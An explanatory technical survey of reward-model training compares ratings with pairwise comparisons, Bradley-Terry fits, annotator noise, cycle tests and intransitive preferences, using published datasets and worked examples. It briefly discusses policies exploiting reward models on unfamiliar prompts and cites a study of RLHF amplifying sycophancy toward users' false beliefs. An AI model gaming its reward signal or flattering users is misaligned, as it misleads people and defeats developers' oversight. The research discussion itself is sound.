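Datasets of ratings and datasets of comparisons usually contain different prompts, responses and annotators, so if a reward model trained on one kind does better, the format may not be the reason. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the source of the weighted loss described earlier, Wang and colleagues tried to remove this problem by publishing graded comparisons of the same pairs of responses that the HelpSteer2 annotators had rated.

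### Two judgments of every pair

For each prompt, three to five annotators rated both responses and then chose one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. They could mark both responses as invalid if picking a winner was pointless, and the researchers left those judgments out.

To merge the rest, the researchers coded the six grades from −3 to 3 without a zero. As with the ratings, they kept the three answers that agreed best, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, answers of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0. They dropped about 10% of the prompts because the three answers were more than 2 points apart, and then dropped the 22% of the remaining pairs whose overall preference was 0. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

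Agreement between annotators, measured in the same way as for the ratings, rose from 0.49 for the raw answers to 0.84 after the merging and the first filter, and to 0.88 without the zeros. The raw figure is more informative because such filters raise agreement automatically. It is close to the 0.47 for the first round of helpfulness ratings, so there is little sign that annotators were more consistent when comparing responses than when rating them.

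Ratings and comparisons usually agreed. Of the strongest preferences, 93% were between responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by 3 or 4 points, and 58% of the slight preferences were between responses whose ratings differed by 1. But about 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of these. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can distinguish between responses that receive the same rating on a five-point scale.

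That is probably right, but the 45.5% overstates it. Suppose two responses are equally good and each annotator picks one at random as slightly better. Three annotators would then all agree 25% of the time, but among five, at least three always agree, and the merging rule keeps exactly those three. The guidelines also required annotators to prefer the shorter answer when two responses were otherwise tied, so some of the consistent preferences may reflect that guideline.

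The order of the tasks matters too. Annotators rated the responses before comparing them, and someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 is unlikely to choose the one with the 3. The correlation of 0.90 between the two formats is therefore probably higher than it would be if different people had given the ratings and the comparisons.

### What the RewardBench scores can bear

Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The table gives their overall scores on RewardBench.

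| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Weighted ("scaled") Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with a margin | 93.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, then regression | 92.2 |

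They conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the loss uses everything the annotators reported, including the strength of their preferences. The scores are consistent with this, but they aren't reliable enough to rank the methods. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score of 93 has a standard error of about half a point. Each score is also the best of up to twelve, because the researchers tried three learning rates with up to four checkpoints each and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on RewardBench. When they later removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the 93.7 became 93.3. That change could be due to leaked prompts or to ordinary variation between training runs, but either way it is larger than the 0.3-point difference between regression and the weighted loss.

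The 1.5-point gap between regression and plain Bradley-Terry is harder to dismiss, but the training data weren't perfectly matched. The regression models trained on ratings for about 10,000 prompts, including many that the comparison filters removed. The advantage also depended on the subject, since plain Bradley-Terry scored higher than regression on reasoning (97.9 to 95.8) but lower on safety (90.5 to 94.6).

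A more direct test keeps the loss fixed and changes only the labels. The researchers turned the helpfulness ratings into pairs, with the higher-rated response as the winner, and trained a reward model on them with the weighted loss after regression. It scored 92.9, while the model trained on real comparisons scored 93.7. They also trained policies on both kinds of pairs with direct preference optimization.

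| Benchmark | How GPT-4 Turbo judges | Pairs made from ratings | Real comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Compares with another model's response | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| Arena Hard | Compares with another model's response | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| MT-Bench | Scores each response from 1 to 10 | 8.61 | 8.66 |

Real comparisons gave a clear advantage on AlpacaEval and a smaller one on Arena Hard, but almost none on MT-Bench, the only one of the three that uses ratings. The researchers also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints, which may have narrowed the difference there.

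The scores are now out of date. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 94.1 on RewardBench after a further adjustment of its weights, and led more than 140 others on 1 October 2024. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, contains more than 40,000 human-annotated samples, including coding, science and multilingual tasks. Reward models trained on it reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, roughly 10 percentage points above the previous best. Those gains came with new data, so they don't show which format is better.

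### How often the two formats contradict each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons independently, using responses from Alpaca, a small language model. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and chose between two responses or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 and a 4 became a win for the response rated 5. The table covers 500 pairs judged by people and about 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

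| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper reports that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involve ties. When both formats produced a winner, the higher-rated response differed from the chosen one about a third of the time.

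The difference in format may not be the main reason people's ratings and choices disagree, because annotators using the same format disagree about as much. Ratings and choices agreed on 63.1% of pairs, while one person's choices agreed with the majority of three others on 62.7%. Both figures give half credit when one judgment is a tie and the other picks a winner.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people also apply different criteria when rating responses than when comparing them. Their abstract describes annotators who rated dense responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In an example they discuss, however, annotators preferred the denser response when comparing and penalized its density when rating. These few examples point in opposite directions, so they don't establish a general rule about how the criteria differ.

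### Evaluation that favors its own format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo by regression and another on its choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses. People judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, again using both ratings and choices.

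When people compared responses directly, Alpaca without selection won 33.9% of the time. Selecting responses with the reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the choices model. The researchers say that in each form of evaluation, the reward model trained on the same format did better. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator. The pattern also held when they converted the ratings into pairs before training, so the choice of loss doesn't explain it.

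The model trained on choices led by 5.9 points under direct comparison, but the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 under rating, which is well within sampling error on 553 instructions. The policies trained on HelpSteer2 show a similar pattern, with a large difference under comparison and almost none under scoring. One possible reason is that ratings tie more often, which makes small differences harder to detect. Whatever the reason, a developer who tests with comparisons alone may overestimate the benefit of training on them. The choices also cost more, at $600 for 46,500 against $150 for 24,600 ratings, and almost half of them were ties, which the Bradley-Terry loss couldn't use.

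### AI judges that score or compare

Knowing the right answer makes it easier to test whether an AI judge compares more accurately than it scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) used Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with a numerical reward. Two Gemini models read 2,046 descriptions, each covering a flight from some moment onward. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked groups of descriptions, and compared some in pairs. The table shows how often each method ordered a pair the same way as the true reward, with half credit for ties.

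| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two | Tied pairs when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Flash, the stronger judge, was slightly better than Flash-Lite at ranking but slightly worse at scoring. So many pairs tied because Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, almost half of the total between them. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also produced many ties, but by giving most responses a 5 or a 6.

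Ties don't explain the whole difference. When tied pairs are excluded, Flash-Lite's scores were right on about 63% of pairs, nearly as often as its rankings. Flash's scores were right on only about 61%, so they were less accurate than its rankings even without ties.

The benchmark partly explains the modest accuracy of every format. The judges' rankings were always right when exactly one of two landers crashed, but they agreed with the reward only 62% to 66% of the time when one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In most of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, but its engines were firing slightly, so it didn't receive the landing bonus. The judges' instructions didn't mention this rule.

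### Simulated feedback of six types

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated ratings and comparisons as well as demonstrations, corrections of imperfect behavior, scores for groups of similar situations ("descriptions"), and comparisons between such groups. They trained a separate reward model on each type, using squared error for scores and the Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons, and then trained policies in ten robot and driving environments.

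No type of feedback was best on every task. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually gave the best policies, but demonstrations did best on a swimming robot task. Comparisons, the standard choice, often did no better than the alternatives. Noise reduced accuracy more for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on descriptions.

These simulations favor ratings because the researchers divided the range of true returns into ten equal bins, which made the steps between ratings equal and gave every simulated annotator the same scale. Human ratings may not have either property. The noise results also depend on how much noise the researchers added to each type of feedback, and they chose those amounts without measurements of people.

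The experiments also cast doubt on whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how well policies trained on it will perform. On a simulated humanoid, policies came close to expert performance even though their reward models correlated only weakly with the true reward. On a four-legged robot, the reward models correlated highly with the true reward, but the policies were mediocre.

Metz and colleagues combined the six reward models by averaging their predictions, with or without extra weight for the more certain ones. The average matched the best single feedback type on a running robot, but did no better than a typical single type on a walking robot. Each model learns only from its own data before the averaging, so the ratings can't correct the reward model trained on comparisons, or vice versa.

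### One latent reward, two noise levels

A joint model instead fits a single latent reward to all the answers at once and gives each format its own precision. For comparisons and thumbs-up ratings,

$$P(A \succ B) = F\big(\beta_1 (r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad P(\text{thumbs-up for } A) = F\big(\beta_0 (r_A - c)\big),$$

where $F$ is the logistic or the cumulative normal curve, $c$ is the cut point for a thumbs-up, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ are the precisions of comparisons and ratings. A higher precision means less noise. The unit of the rewards is again arbitrary, so the data identify only the ratio of the two precisions.

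A wrong value for the ratio distorts the rewards. Suppose A and B have rewards of 2 and 1, the curve is logistic, and the cut point is 1.5. Comparisons have a precision of 1 and ratings a precision of 0.5. A then wins 73.1% of comparisons and gets a thumbs-up from 56.2% of annotators, compared with 43.8% for B. Those thumbs-up rates differ by 0.5 in log-odds.

Under a model that wrongly assumes equal precision, the ratings imply a reward gap of 0.5, while the comparisons imply a gap of 1. The fitted gap falls between the two and depends on how much data of each kind there is. With 100 comparisons and 100 ratings of each response, it is 0.81. Raising this to 300 ratings of each response lowers it to 0.68, so collecting more ratings makes the estimate worse. If annotators had compared only A with B and rated only B and C, the model would place A above B by 1 and B above C by just 0.5, although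 the true gaps are equal.

A model that estimates the precisions avoids this. The ratings differ by 0.5 in log-odds and the comparisons by 1, so the model can give ratings half the precision of comparisons and fit both with a gap of 1. This works only if some responses have both ratings and comparisons, which is a good reason to collect an overlapping set such as HelpSteer2's. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, earlier work by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that a single latent scale can fit human ratings and comparisons well if the model allows the two formats to have different amounts of noise.

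### Mixing formats under a budget

*Selecting the Best Few*, a paper from October 2026, uses this model to decide which judgment to collect next when picking the best few items from a pool of 10 to 160. In the main simulations, ratings are right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. A rating costs 1 unit, a comparison costs 2 or 3, and the budget is 4 units per item. The algorithm favors judgments that reduce uncertainty about items near the selection cutoff. Near the end, it usually switches to judgments most likely to improve the selection immediately.

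The first half of the budget goes mostly to ratings, first of all the items and then mainly of the promising ones. In the second half, comparisons gradually replace ratings, mainly between items near the cutoff.

With ratings alone, the shortfall between the selected items and the true best was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with the mixed method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. Raising the cost to three times that of a rating increased the shortfall by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixed method. A restricted version of the algorithm still chose which items to judge, but had to spend the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons. It did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

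The simulations also show that underestimating annotators' accuracy can make the results worse. When ratings were right 85% of the time and comparisons 90%, but the algorithm assumed 75% and 85%, the shortfall was 41% larger with 80 items and 74% larger with 160 than with the true values. Good items collected thumbs-ups faster than the assumed accuracy implied, so the algorithm's estimates for them became overconfident, and it moved on to comparisons before rating enough of the other items. Overestimating accuracy did not cause similar harm in these tests.

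All of this concerns a fixed pool of items with repeated judgments. But a reward model has to generalize to new responses, and most of its training responses have only a few judgments each.

### Training one network with both losses

For neural reward models, a simpler way to use both formats is to add the two losses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, gave one network two outputs. The first learns from about 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second learns to predict HelpSteer2's attribute ratings with a squared-error loss. The rated responses also appear among the comparisons, so the ratings add labels but no new text.

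The main test was whether a policy could exploit the reward model on prompts unlike those in its training data. The researchers used a reward model's scores to train policies and, separately, to select the best of up to 405 responses. They then scored the results with a larger reward model. With several earlier methods, the larger model's score stopped rising or fell as the trained reward model's score rose. This did not happen with the joint model in either test.

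Training the two reward models separately and averaging their scores worked less well, and in the selection test it did worse than Bradley-Terry alone. The researchers attribute this to the weaker ratings model. With joint training, the comparison output did about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings output, so the ratings had evidently improved the representation of responses that both outputs share. Zhang and colleagues report that training on comparisons also improved ratings, letting a ratings model with 7 billion parameters outperform one with 70 billion.

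Their theorem explains less than the experiments do. It guarantees that a response's average predicted rating is at least a constant times its comparison score, minus an error term. This guarantee is informative only if the error term is small, because the theorem assumes bounded features, which bound both scores, and a large enough error term would then always satisfy the inequality.

Adding the losses also leaves the model with two outputs on separate scales, not a single latent reward. The relative weight of the losses takes the place of an estimated noise level. Squared error with a weight of 1, as in this paper, amounts to assuming normal noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 rating points, however noisy the annotators actually are.

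### Graders that write rubrics

Some reward models in 2026 are language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. Their developers have to choose a format for both the verdict and the training data. Yu's results favor asking a general-purpose judge to rank or compare. But in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, models trained to write a comparison and then name the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, lower than all the models that scored each response separately. The format that annotators find easiest may therefore not be the best one for a reward model's output.

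Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, train a grader for generated images on both ratings and comparisons. The grader writes a list of criteria for each case, checks whether the image meets each one, and then gives the image a score. It learns first from about 48,000 scored examples and then from about 4,000 preference pairs. The pairs are included because two images with similar scores can still differ in ways that matter.

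In that second stage, a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula pushed the scores of preferred and rejected images toward opposite ends of the scale, because a wider gap always increased the reward. Bai and colleagues replaced it with one that gives a score full reward once it clears the other image's average by a set margin. Widening the gap further adds no reward, so the grader can learn the order from comparisons and still use the middle of its rating scale.

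## When some comparisons are noisier than others

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split between two responses means that they are equally good. But annotators also split evenly when one response is much better and the difference is hard to see. If a fluent explanation contains a wrong step, annotators who don't check that step may choose by tone, by length or at random. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A Bradley-Terry fit gives a small reward gap in both cases, which is worrying because the flaws developers most want to catch are often the hardest to notice.

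### A sensitivity for each pair

Xing's model gives each pair of responses its own sensitivity and its own default:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(r_A - r_B).$$

The gap $r_A - r_B$ is the one annotators would report after checking everything that matters. The sensitivity $\beta_{AB}$, which is never negative, determines how strongly that gap affects their choice. The default $\eta_{AB}$ is a bias unrelated to the gap, such as a habit of picking the first response or the more confident one. If every sensitivity is 1 and every default is 0, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With a sensitivity of 0.05 and a default of 0, A beats C only 52.5% of the time despite the true gap of 2, and fitting Bradley-Terry to that pair gives an estimated gap of 0.1.

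The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine something only as much as seems worth the effort. The theory implies this exact formula only under special conditions, and Xing uses it as a simplified description of how annotators behave.

### The cycle test

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for each pair are the difference between two rewards, so they cancel around any closed loop:

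$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, some set of rewards fits them exactly. One such set gives C a reward of 0 and every other response the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons leading to C. Because all loops sum to zero, every chain from a given response to C gives the same total.

A sensitivity shared by all pairs passes this test because it only multiplies every reward by the same number, but sensitivities that differ between pairs generally fail it.

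Passing the test doesn't show that the rewards are right. Suppose every sensitivity is 1, but annotators like short answers, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a short answer against a long one. B and C are short, so the fitted rewards are 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 1.5 for C. These rewards match the annotators' choices perfectly but put B first. The test also can't be used when a prompt has only one pair of responses, as is common in preference data.

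### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Xing gives an example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. The sensitivity is $\varepsilon$ for A against B, $\varepsilon/2$ for A against C and $5\varepsilon$ for B against C, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Something similar could happen with the answers about the South African president. B and C differ almost only in the name, so the error stands out. A also differs from C in length and tone, which may distract annotators from the error.

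Multiplying each pair's sensitivity by its gap gives log-odds of $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C. In each pair, most annotators pick the better response. But the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$, so no rewards fit them exactly.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the fitted rewards of A and B, with C at 0, and let annotators compare each pair equally often. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For A and B, this means

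$$\sigma(x-y) + \sigma(x) = \sigma(\varepsilon) + \sigma(\varepsilon),$$
$$\sigma(y-x) + \sigma(y) = \sigma(-\varepsilon) + \sigma(5\varepsilon).$$

Near zero, $\sigma(t)$ is approximately $1/2 + t/4$. Substituting this and canceling the constants leaves

$$2x - y = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2y - x = 4\varepsilon.$$

Adding twice the first equation to the second gives $3x = 8\varepsilon$. A's fitted reward is therefore $8\varepsilon/3$ and B's is $10\varepsilon/3$, so B ranks first.

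The reversal also occurs at larger values of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Solving the equations without the approximation gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their total wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times, because B's easy wins over C outweigh its losses to A. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which predicts wins from one response at a time, would make the same mistake.

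The result also depends on which pairs the developers chose to collect. For small $\varepsilon$, it is a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs.

| Share of comparisons (A–B : A–C : B–C) | A's fitted reward | B's fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 2.67ε | 3.33ε |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 3.00ε | 3.00ε |
| 4 : 1 : 1 | 3.22ε | 2.78ε |
| 1 : 0 : 1 | 6.00ε | 5.00ε |
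| 0 : 1 : 1 | 1.00ε | 5.00ε |

Annotators behave identically in every row. The error is largest in the last row, where nobody compares A with B directly. The cycle test can't detect the error there because the data contain no loop.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the Bradley-Terry score by a least-squares fit that weights every pair equally, so the target doesn't depend on how often each pair is compared. In this example, though, equal weights put B first.

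### Why more comparisons don't separate gap from sensitivity

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the log-odds for A over B are 0.4. These log-odds could come from a gap of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.4, or from a gap of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.1. More votes on the pair make the estimate of the product more precise but don't help separate the gap from the sensitivity.

Xing proves that the same holds for whole sets of responses. If each pair can have its own sensitivity and there are no defaults, any rewards that agree with the majorities fit the data perfectly. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0. If each pair can also have its own default, every set of rewards fits, including those that put C first. A larger network or a different loss can't resolve this, because the choices don't contain the information needed to tell these rewards apart.

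Even if developers knew the sensitivity, they would need more comparisons when it is low. Suppose they know that the gap between two responses is 1, but not which one is better. Under Xing's lower bound, keeping the chance of error to 5% takes at least 4 comparisons when the sensitivity is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

This qualifies the earlier advice to compare responses that are close in reward. If annotators split almost evenly between two responses because they can't see the difference, their choices provide almost no information. Developers would do better to raise the sensitivity, for example by giving annotators more time, sources to check or help from an AI system.

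### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, where the items are language models instead of single responses. The dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The measure was the share of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. The observed share was 4.2%. Randomness in the votes produces some loops, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated votes from it 2,000 times. The simulated shares averaged 2.5% and were rarely as high as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

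The departure from Bradley-Terry therefore looks real but small. In the example with A, B and C, the same share is 31%. The best set of scores for the Arena models loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. No single loop stands out. The result weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side, and disappears when the analysis then includes pairs with fewer votes as well.

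The votes don't show that uneven attention caused the loops. The votes on each pair of models come from many prompts and voters, so a model that is good at code and bad at poetry could produce a loop even if no one misjudged a response. Xing describes the finding as consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it.

### Response times and gaze

In Xing's second dataset, 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the difference in quality, from 0 to 3 steps, so the right answer was known. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 1.14 per step overall, but by 0.45 to 2.70 for individual participants. So the same difference in quality can produce very different choice probabilities, although here the variation was between people, not between pairs.

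A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. An extra second looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in quality. This resembles the effect of a default, but people may also look longer at the option they already intend to choose.

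Xing concludes that response times could help separate a near-tie from a large but unresolved difference. The usual model of response times, the drift-diffusion model, suggests a limit to this. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this model, in which evidence builds up at an average rate $\mu$, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier at $+a$ or $-a$. Here $\mu$ is the perceived reward gap and $a$ represents caution. The log-odds of the choice are $2a\mu$, and the average decision time is $a\tanh(a\mu)/\mu$.

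A 60–40 split can come from a small perceived gap and a cautious annotator ($\mu = 0.2$, $a = 1$) or from a larger perceived gap and a hasty one ($\mu = 0.8$, $a = 0.25$). Timing distinguishes the two cases, because decisions take 0.99 units on average in the first and 0.06 in the second. But an unnoticed flaw leaves $\mu$ near zero, so it produces even choices and slow decisions, just as a real tie does. The bars don't test this case, because the difference between them was plainly visible.

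Most of the evidence that response times improve reward models comes from simulations. Sawarni and colleagues generated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, including for a dataset of image preferences. Their method estimated rewards more accurately than one using choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of model to show that a reward model can adapt to new kinds of annotators when it has both choices and times, but not, in general, when it has choices alone.

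*ResponseRank* matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data when response times were simulated. It found no useful signal in the real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons of texts. The MultiPref annotators also had to grade and justify their choices, so the recorded times may not have shown how long they spent deciding. Long texts also take longer to read, so a slow answer may only reflect the length of the text.

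### Learning the noise scale or the link function

Another remedy is to learn how noisy the comparisons are. Khorasani and colleagues give each prompt $p$ a noise scale $q(p)$, so that the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is $\sigma\big((r_A - r_B)/q(p)\big)$. Choices alone again determine only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale.

Known margins can sometimes determine the noise scale. Suppose a model subtracts a margin from each reward gap and then divides by the noise scale. If the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C, they equal the gaps between fixed rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the scale remains unknown. If all three margins are 1, no fixed rewards have those gaps, and the scale follows from the model's scores. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the scale can be determined exactly when no fixed rewards have gaps equal to the margins.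 A prompt with a single comparison never meets this condition.

They therefore trained one small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. On 800 test prompts, their best policy won 65.3% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the same method with a constant scale won 56.6%. A reward model judged the responses, and each policy came from one training run. They caution that the learned scale may reflect errors in their preliminary models instead of annotation noise. Because the scale is the same for every response to a prompt, it leaves the order of A, B and C unchanged and can't correct Xing's reversal.

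Developers could also learn the link function. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) warns that a wrong link function can bias the rewards and misalign the policy, and develops a way to train policies without assuming the function's shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts from the logistic curve, then alternates between adjusting the items' scores for the current curve and fitting a new curve to the observed win rates. The new curve only has to treat both items symmetrically and never fall as the gap between their scores grows.

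The method usually improved the rankings in tests on simulated comparisons and on football, baseball and tennis data. Too many rounds of adjustment led to overfitting, and after the first round the method can settle on scores that aren't the best available. Some of the gains came from cases with little data, where the learned curve was less extreme than the logistic one, so they don't all show that the logistic curve was wrong.

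No curve shared by all pairs can fit Xing's example. Under a shared curve, if A's reward is at least as high as B's, A must beat C at least as often as B does. In the example, A usually beats B, but A beats C only 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C is at least the larger of those two win rates.

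### Intransitive preferences

In Xing's example, majorities still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so their preferences are transitive. The example fails the cycle test only because of how strong those preferences are. Uneven sensitivity alone can't make majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because without defaults, a sensitivity can shrink a preference to nothing but can't reverse it.

People can have truly intransitive preferences. Amos Tversky showed this in 1969 with gambles that traded the chance of winning against the size of the prize. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, whose chances were nearly equal, but chose the better chance when comparing the two extremes, so their preferences formed a cycle. Perception played a part even here, because Tversky drew the chances as shaded parts of a circle, where small differences are hard to see.

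AI annotators are also inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) had seven language models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. In nearly all cases, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were too large for a single ordering with independent noise to explain. The violations remained significant when the wording and order of presentation were fixed.

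Two of the tasks involved moral dilemmas and jokes, but the other two involved facts, such as which of two cities has more people. City populations have a correct order, so violations there come from faulty judgments, not from unusual values. Chawla and colleagues list three ways coherent preferences can produce a loop: options with several attributes, correlated noise and the pooling of different orderings. They favor pooling as the explanation for loops in language models.

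Some preference models drop the single reward and can represent loops, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A simple version gives each response two numbers and scores A against B as $a_1b_2 - a_2b_1$. Swapping the responses flips the sign, as it should. If three responses are arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, each one beats the next by the same amount, and the last beats the first.

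*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained a larger model of this kind on cyclic preferences. The model predicted unseen pairs from the same datasets almost perfectly, which Bradley-Terry couldn't do. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

A model that doesn't assign each response a single reward would predict all three majorities correctly in Xing's example, so it would avoid the reversal. But it would also reproduce the annotators' mistakes. If a default leads most of them to choose a worse response, the model learns that the worse response wins. The model also doesn't provide a single score to maximize, so developers have to train the policy to win against other policies.

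### When the order survives

Developers who use a reward model only to pick responses might not mind distorted gaps between rewards, since selection needs only order consistency. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. In Xing's example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 agree with every majority, but fitting Bradley-Terry doesn't produce such a reward, even with unlimited data.

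A sensitivity shared by all responses to a prompt preserves their order, even if it differs between prompts. This is guaranteed only if each response has its own free score. A network that must use the same features for every prompt can still get the order wrong, for instance by giving too little weight to accuracy because annotators often miss errors.

A wrong link function also keeps the order if annotators compare all pairs equally often, because a better response then wins more comparisons. With an incomplete set of pairs, the order can change. Suppose response A has a reward of 2, B has 1.9, D has 0.9 and C has 0, and the true link function is the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve from Yamasaki's simulations. Annotators compare only three pairs, in which A beats C 85.2% of the time, B beats D 75.0% of the time, and D beats C 73.3% of the time. Bradley-Terry wrongly ranks B above A, because it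 places A 1.75 above C but places B 2.11 above C by adding the log-odds for B over D and D over C.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a condition under which the direction of an average preference survives a misspecified fit. They compare responses that agree with a user's false belief with responses that correct it. If annotators' average log-odds favor one group, the fitted rewards favor it too, provided the average exceeds

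$$\frac{e}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

Here $e$ is the average error in the fitted probabilities across the two groups, and all true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the average error is 2 percentage points and the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22 to guarantee the right order, which corresponds to a 55.5% preference. For A against B in Xing's example, the fitted probability is off by 13 points, and the log-odds are 0.4, below the 0.54 needed for the guarantee.

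## When annotators disagree and their answers are pooled

Even if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, their pooled answers may not fit any Bradley-Terry model. This happens when the annotators have different rewards, which is a separate problem from using a rating scale differently or from noise that varies by pair.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B by 1 reward unit, and 20% prefer B to A by 6. The average gap is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4, so B is better on average. But A wins 73.1% of the majority's comparisons and 0.2% of the minority's, or 58.5% overall. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons therefore puts A ahead by 0.34, the log-odds of 58.5%.

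The order reverses because the logistic curve flattens at large gaps. The minority already chooses B 99.8% of the time, so a stronger preference could hardly change its answers. If it preferred B by 12 instead of 6, the average gap would fall to −1.6, but the fitted gap would still be 0.34.

Adding a third response shows that the pooled answers don't follow a Bradley-Terry model. Let the rewards of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0 for the majority and 0, 6 and 0 for the minority. The pooled log-odds are 0.34 for A over B and 1.29 for B over C. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for A over C would be the sum of these, about 1.6, but they are 1.4. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot, in general, represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

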